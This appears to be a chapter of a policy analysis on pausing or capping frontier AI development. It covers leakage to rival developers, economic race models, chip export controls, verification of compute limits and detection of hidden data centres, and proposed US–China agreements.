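The developers' pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so rivals had little time to gain from them. A restriction that lasts for years gives customers, researchers and investors time to move to developers it does not cover. This leakage can shrink the restriction's benefit or turn it into a loss.

### The leakage condition

The basic condition for a useful cap compared the harm it avoids with the benefits it gives up in one economy. Call the difference *A*, the net harm avoided at home. Suppose that a share *ℓ* of the restricted activity moves to a rival, and that moving all of it would add net harm *B* abroad. The restriction then raises welfare only if

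*A* > *ℓ*·*B*.

If a restriction prevents $10 billion of expected harm and gives up $6 billion of benefits, *A* is $4 billion. If 40% of the activity then moves to an equally careful rival, *B* is also $4 billion and the restriction still gains $2.4 billion. Moving to an equally careful rival can reduce the gain but cannot reverse it unless the activity grows when it moves.

A less careful rival might cause $20 billion of harm for the same $6 billion of benefits, which makes *B* $14 billion. If 40% of the activity moves abroad, it adds $5.6 billion of net harm there, and the restriction's $4 billion gain becomes a $1.6 billion loss. If only 20% moves, the added harm is $2.8 billion and the restriction still produces a net gain of $1.2 billion. The restriction breaks even when 4/14 of the activity moves, or about 29%.

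A restriction is harder to justify if the government counts only the effects on its own citizens. If they bear all the harm from the relocated activity and get none of the benefits, 40% leakage to an equally careful rival adds $4 billion of harm, which cancels the restriction's entire gain.

The share can also be negative. Rivals copy the leader's methods, so slowing the leader may slow them too.

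### Export controls, model lags and a dropped pledge

No country has capped its most capable AI, so no one has measured *ℓ* directly. The closest evidence comes from the opposite policy, holding back a rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or under 6%. China's true share may be higher, because Epoch could not identify the owners of some of the other chips and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

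The controls hurt Chinese developers but did not stop them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. In January 2025, DeepSeek nevertheless released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. It had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had built with slower connections to comply with the first version of the controls. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the slower connections, which is evidence against the proposal to cap training by slowing the connections between chips.

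Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. In October 2025 it had estimated an average lag of about three months for open-weight models, including American ones. A lag in test scores may not match the lag in dangerous abilities, and nobody knows how long the Chinese lag would have been without the controls. The controls also have drawbacks at home and abroad. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that they cover more than a dozen countries and block harmless uses along with military ones.

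Companies worry about leakage too. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leakage condition applies here to a single company. If rivals are close behind and less careful, a company that pauses loses customers to them and makes the world no safer. Every other company can reason the same way, and then nobody pauses. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses", but that was too strong, since the companies made short pauses later that year.

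### Models of the race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Several economic models offer possible explanations for this difficulty.

The earliest model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

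Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The follower can overtake by choosing slightly less safety than *s* − *Δ*, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)·*s*. To stay ahead, the leader must keep the first amount no larger than the second, so it chooses

*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

or full safety if that is more than 1. With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 20%, and halving the lead instead raises it to 80%. A restriction that lets the follower draw level can therefore make the winner less careful. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can add to the danger, and that it rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

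More competitors also make the race riskier in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hit them even if they stayed out.

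In that model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that firms with more to spend can invest in safety as well as speed. A cap on resources such as compute could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few developers, which roughly describes the industry today.

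*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats the race between two firms as a problem of trust. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where a firm would no longer want to advance even if its rival stood still. Competition therefore lengthens the race but does not make it endless. With one set of the paper's numbers, a monopolist would stop at a scale of about 1.9, while two rivals can go as far as 3.5.

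If each firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, neither may want to stop first, and each can keep racing because the other does, until disaster. Learning faster does not always help. One numerical example treats periods as years and assumes that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. The firms can still stop together if each takes three years on average to learn that the other has stopped. If the average is one year, they always race to disaster, because each loses so little by waiting for proof that neither stops without it. If it is six months, a firm can gain by stopping first, and disaster is no longer certain.

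| Model | Restricting one developer | Restricting one country | Restricting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Raises the danger if it shrinks the leader's lead, lowers it if it holds back a follower | The same, if the teams are countries | A minimum level of safety protects everyone, if officials can verify it |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals should slow down too, if the commitment is credible | Fewer firms means less risk, but limiting the resources of a few firms may add to it | Limits on resources can help or hurt, depending on the number of firms |
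| Fudenberg and Koh | The risk continues until the rival stops as well | The same, if the rivals are countries | Ends the risk once all have stopped, so each must be able to see that the others have |

The first two models disagree about what happens when one developer restrains itself, and Gan (2026) reaches a result between theirs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the takeoff scenario from the previous section to three competing laboratories. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down too, but by less, and most of the benefit is lost.

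If all three published their findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. But foreign rivals could read the findings too, so a policy of publishing them may speed up a race abroad.

Real people seem to respond to rivals much as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between a safe option that moved them forward one step and an unsafe option that moved them one and a half. Fear of falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option, and their taste for risk alone did not explain their choices. Competition can also slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that firms sometimes wait to deploy in order to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

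### When the rival is another country

How long could one country pause before its rival caught up? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and copying from the leader closes a fixed fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

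ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

A follower gains less from copying the leader as the gap closes, so the leader can pause for longer than its lead before the follower catches up. The AI Futures Project suggested that a lead of about six months would take about twelve months to close. For both numbers to hold, copying must account for 81% of the follower's progress at the start of the pause. Nobody has measured this share, and if it is lower, the follower catches up sooner.

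Under these assumptions, a country gains a great deal from pausing alone. If both countries race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader pauses for a year and does safety research, the probability falls to 29%, and if both pause for a year, it falls to 27%. The follower overtakes the leader if a unilateral pause lasts more than a year, but a mutual pause can last longer.

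The probability of catastrophe with a two-year mutual pause depends heavily on when the danger ends. In these figures, it ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its most advanced system, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other country's system, and the probability is 7%. If each country's system instead stays dangerous until that country finishes its own development, the probability is 79%.

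In Gan's model, two domestic rules, a limit on monthly risk and a requirement to use older models for research, make the leader safer but also raise global risk if the follower keeps racing. They delay the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous capability. Reserving minimum shares of computing for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project's case for the risk limit therefore looks much weaker if China does not slow down as well.

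A mutual pause needs some way to deter cheating. Suppose that racing is worth 1.0 to each country, a mutual pause 2.5, and a secret advance that goes unanswered 3.2. If the other side catches the cheating in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating then has no expected advantage if the chance of getting caught is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This threshold is low, but at exactly 32% about two thirds of cheating attempts would still succeed.

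Cheating has to be found before the cheat catches up, which gets harder as compute grows during a pause. A secret programme that would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause would need 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 if it began two years in. Monitoring therefore has to become more intense, and with Gan's invented costs it stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while a verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research extends it to 25.5. The calculation also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, but in the same model, a leader that sat through a three-year pause while the follower cheated would still finish first.

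### Checking a compute rule without checking alignment

Inspectors can enforce a limit on compute without knowing anything about a model's goals, but they need to know which chips exist and what those chips have computed. Baker and colleagues divide this task into checking a developer's declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones.

Verification starts with the owner declaring which chips it has, where they are and what they ran. Inspectors rerun a sample of the reported training to see whether it produces the reported model, and they use power meters to estimate the site's total computing. The reported jobs have to add up to that total. For example, 10,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed for 30 days perform about 10^25 operations. If the owner can account for only 8 × 10^24, the missing 2 × 10^24 would be enough for a training run about half the size of the one that produced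 DeepSeek's R1.

Inspectors also have to determine what chips are being used for, because a rule may allow a company to run existing models for customers but not to train new ones. Devices on the cables between chips could help by detecting the heavy traffic of a large training run. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of its computing goes into generating answers.

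Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done on them. All this evidence can show only whether a developer obeyed a limit on operations, not whether the limit makes anyone safer.

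### The enforcement breaking point

The hardest part of enforcing a compute limit is finding undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the amount of compute at which a policy stops working. They examine three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. As the limit falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail.

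A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a building of its size. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. The table also shows how long each size of facility would take to complete two training runs, again at 40% of top speed.

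| H100 chips or equivalent | Visible from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 790 years |

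A cap of 10^27 operations is well above the level at which enforcement fails, because any site that could exceed it within a few years is fairly easy to spot. A cap of 10^24 is below that level, because a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in a month. A cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall below 10^27 over time.

These estimates apply only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal a site of 10,000 chips, and cannot rule out one of 100,000. They estimate that around a million existing chips may have no traceable owner. Their figure of 10,000 is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

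Tracking new chips is more promising. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for chips that companies bought before the agreement began.

### A proposed agreement with hard caps

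Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out such a system in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition and persuade or pressure other countries to join.

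The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of top speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the cap, so a violator would have to gather many illegal clusters or wait years. The coalition would also ban some research into better algorithms, because they would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the cap.

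These caps are strict. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train it again from scratch, although people could keep using existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a looser cap of 10^25, and two other proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would set it at 10^27. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They accept that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control, and they say the political will for it does not yet exist.

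They expect narrower restrictions to achieve little. An American pause would last perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an agreement between the two countries alone might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. In Gan's model, a lone pause lasts twice as long because of the assumption that followers depend heavily on copying.

### Can any country restrain the frontier?

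In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), the physicist Steven Koonin argues that all such plans will fail because no jurisdiction can constrain AI development worldwide, though he accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. His first reason is that compliance can't be verified. Nuclear weapons need enriched material and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas AI models are software that anyone can copy in seconds, and training one looks like any other computing. The second is that AI brings military power, so states would sign an agreement and then break it, and authoritarian states could do so with less risk of exposure. The third is that restraint means giving up better medicine, forecasts and farming, which voters will not accept for long. A developer that disliked its supervisors could also relocate or publish its models.

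Koonin's point about verification is strong for existing models and small training runs, but much weaker for the largest runs. He suggests that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build a capable system, and that nobody could tell a 70-billion-parameter model in training from a weather forecast. But training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about 18 days, and the company renting them out would notice the customer. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few manufacturers, a physical chokepoint of the kind he says AI lacks. Better algorithms will strengthen his argument over time by lowering the amount of compute that matters towards the breaking point.

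Relocation is also harder than he implies. People and model weights can move quickly, but the largest data centres cannot, and a developer that leaves still needs chips and customers. Market-access rules, such as Europe's, also apply to foreign developers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to the argument from self-interest in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If they are right, cooperation serves each country better. But governments have to believe this to act on it, and one that expects a decisive advantage will reason as Koonin predicts. Even at the Hoover Institution, which published Koonin's paper, the historian Niall Ferguson argues for a rapid move to arms control between the United States and China.

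The third objection may be the hardest to answer. The caps proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave today's applications in place, which reduces the loss, but people would still go without whatever better systems could have done for them. An agreement meant to last for decades would also have to survive many elections.

Koonin would instead require American developers to keep records for a government body to inspect. He would also strengthen defences, fund interpretability research, preserve the American lead and seek narrow agreements on uses such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons. He calls regulation that slows the West without equally slowing others "strategic abdication". His argument assumes that *ℓ* in the leakage condition is large and that foreign developers are less careful. He is right if both are true, but *ℓ* would be small for a short restriction if foreign developers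 are several months behind and depend heavily on copying.

### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

The American government has so far relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to share models with federal evaluators but, as Koonin notes, explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

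Audits could still reduce risk by making companies take more care. In Gan's three-laboratory model, putting a quarter of all computing into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54% even if the race continues at full speed. But the accord does not reduce what each company stands to gain from speeding up. It also binds only its signatories, which do not include Chinese developers.

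Talks with China began at about the same time. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

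The two governments could still prepare for limits. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that they tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. Each could then better judge how close the other was to a dangerous system, and inspectors enforcing a later cap would already have a list of sites to check.
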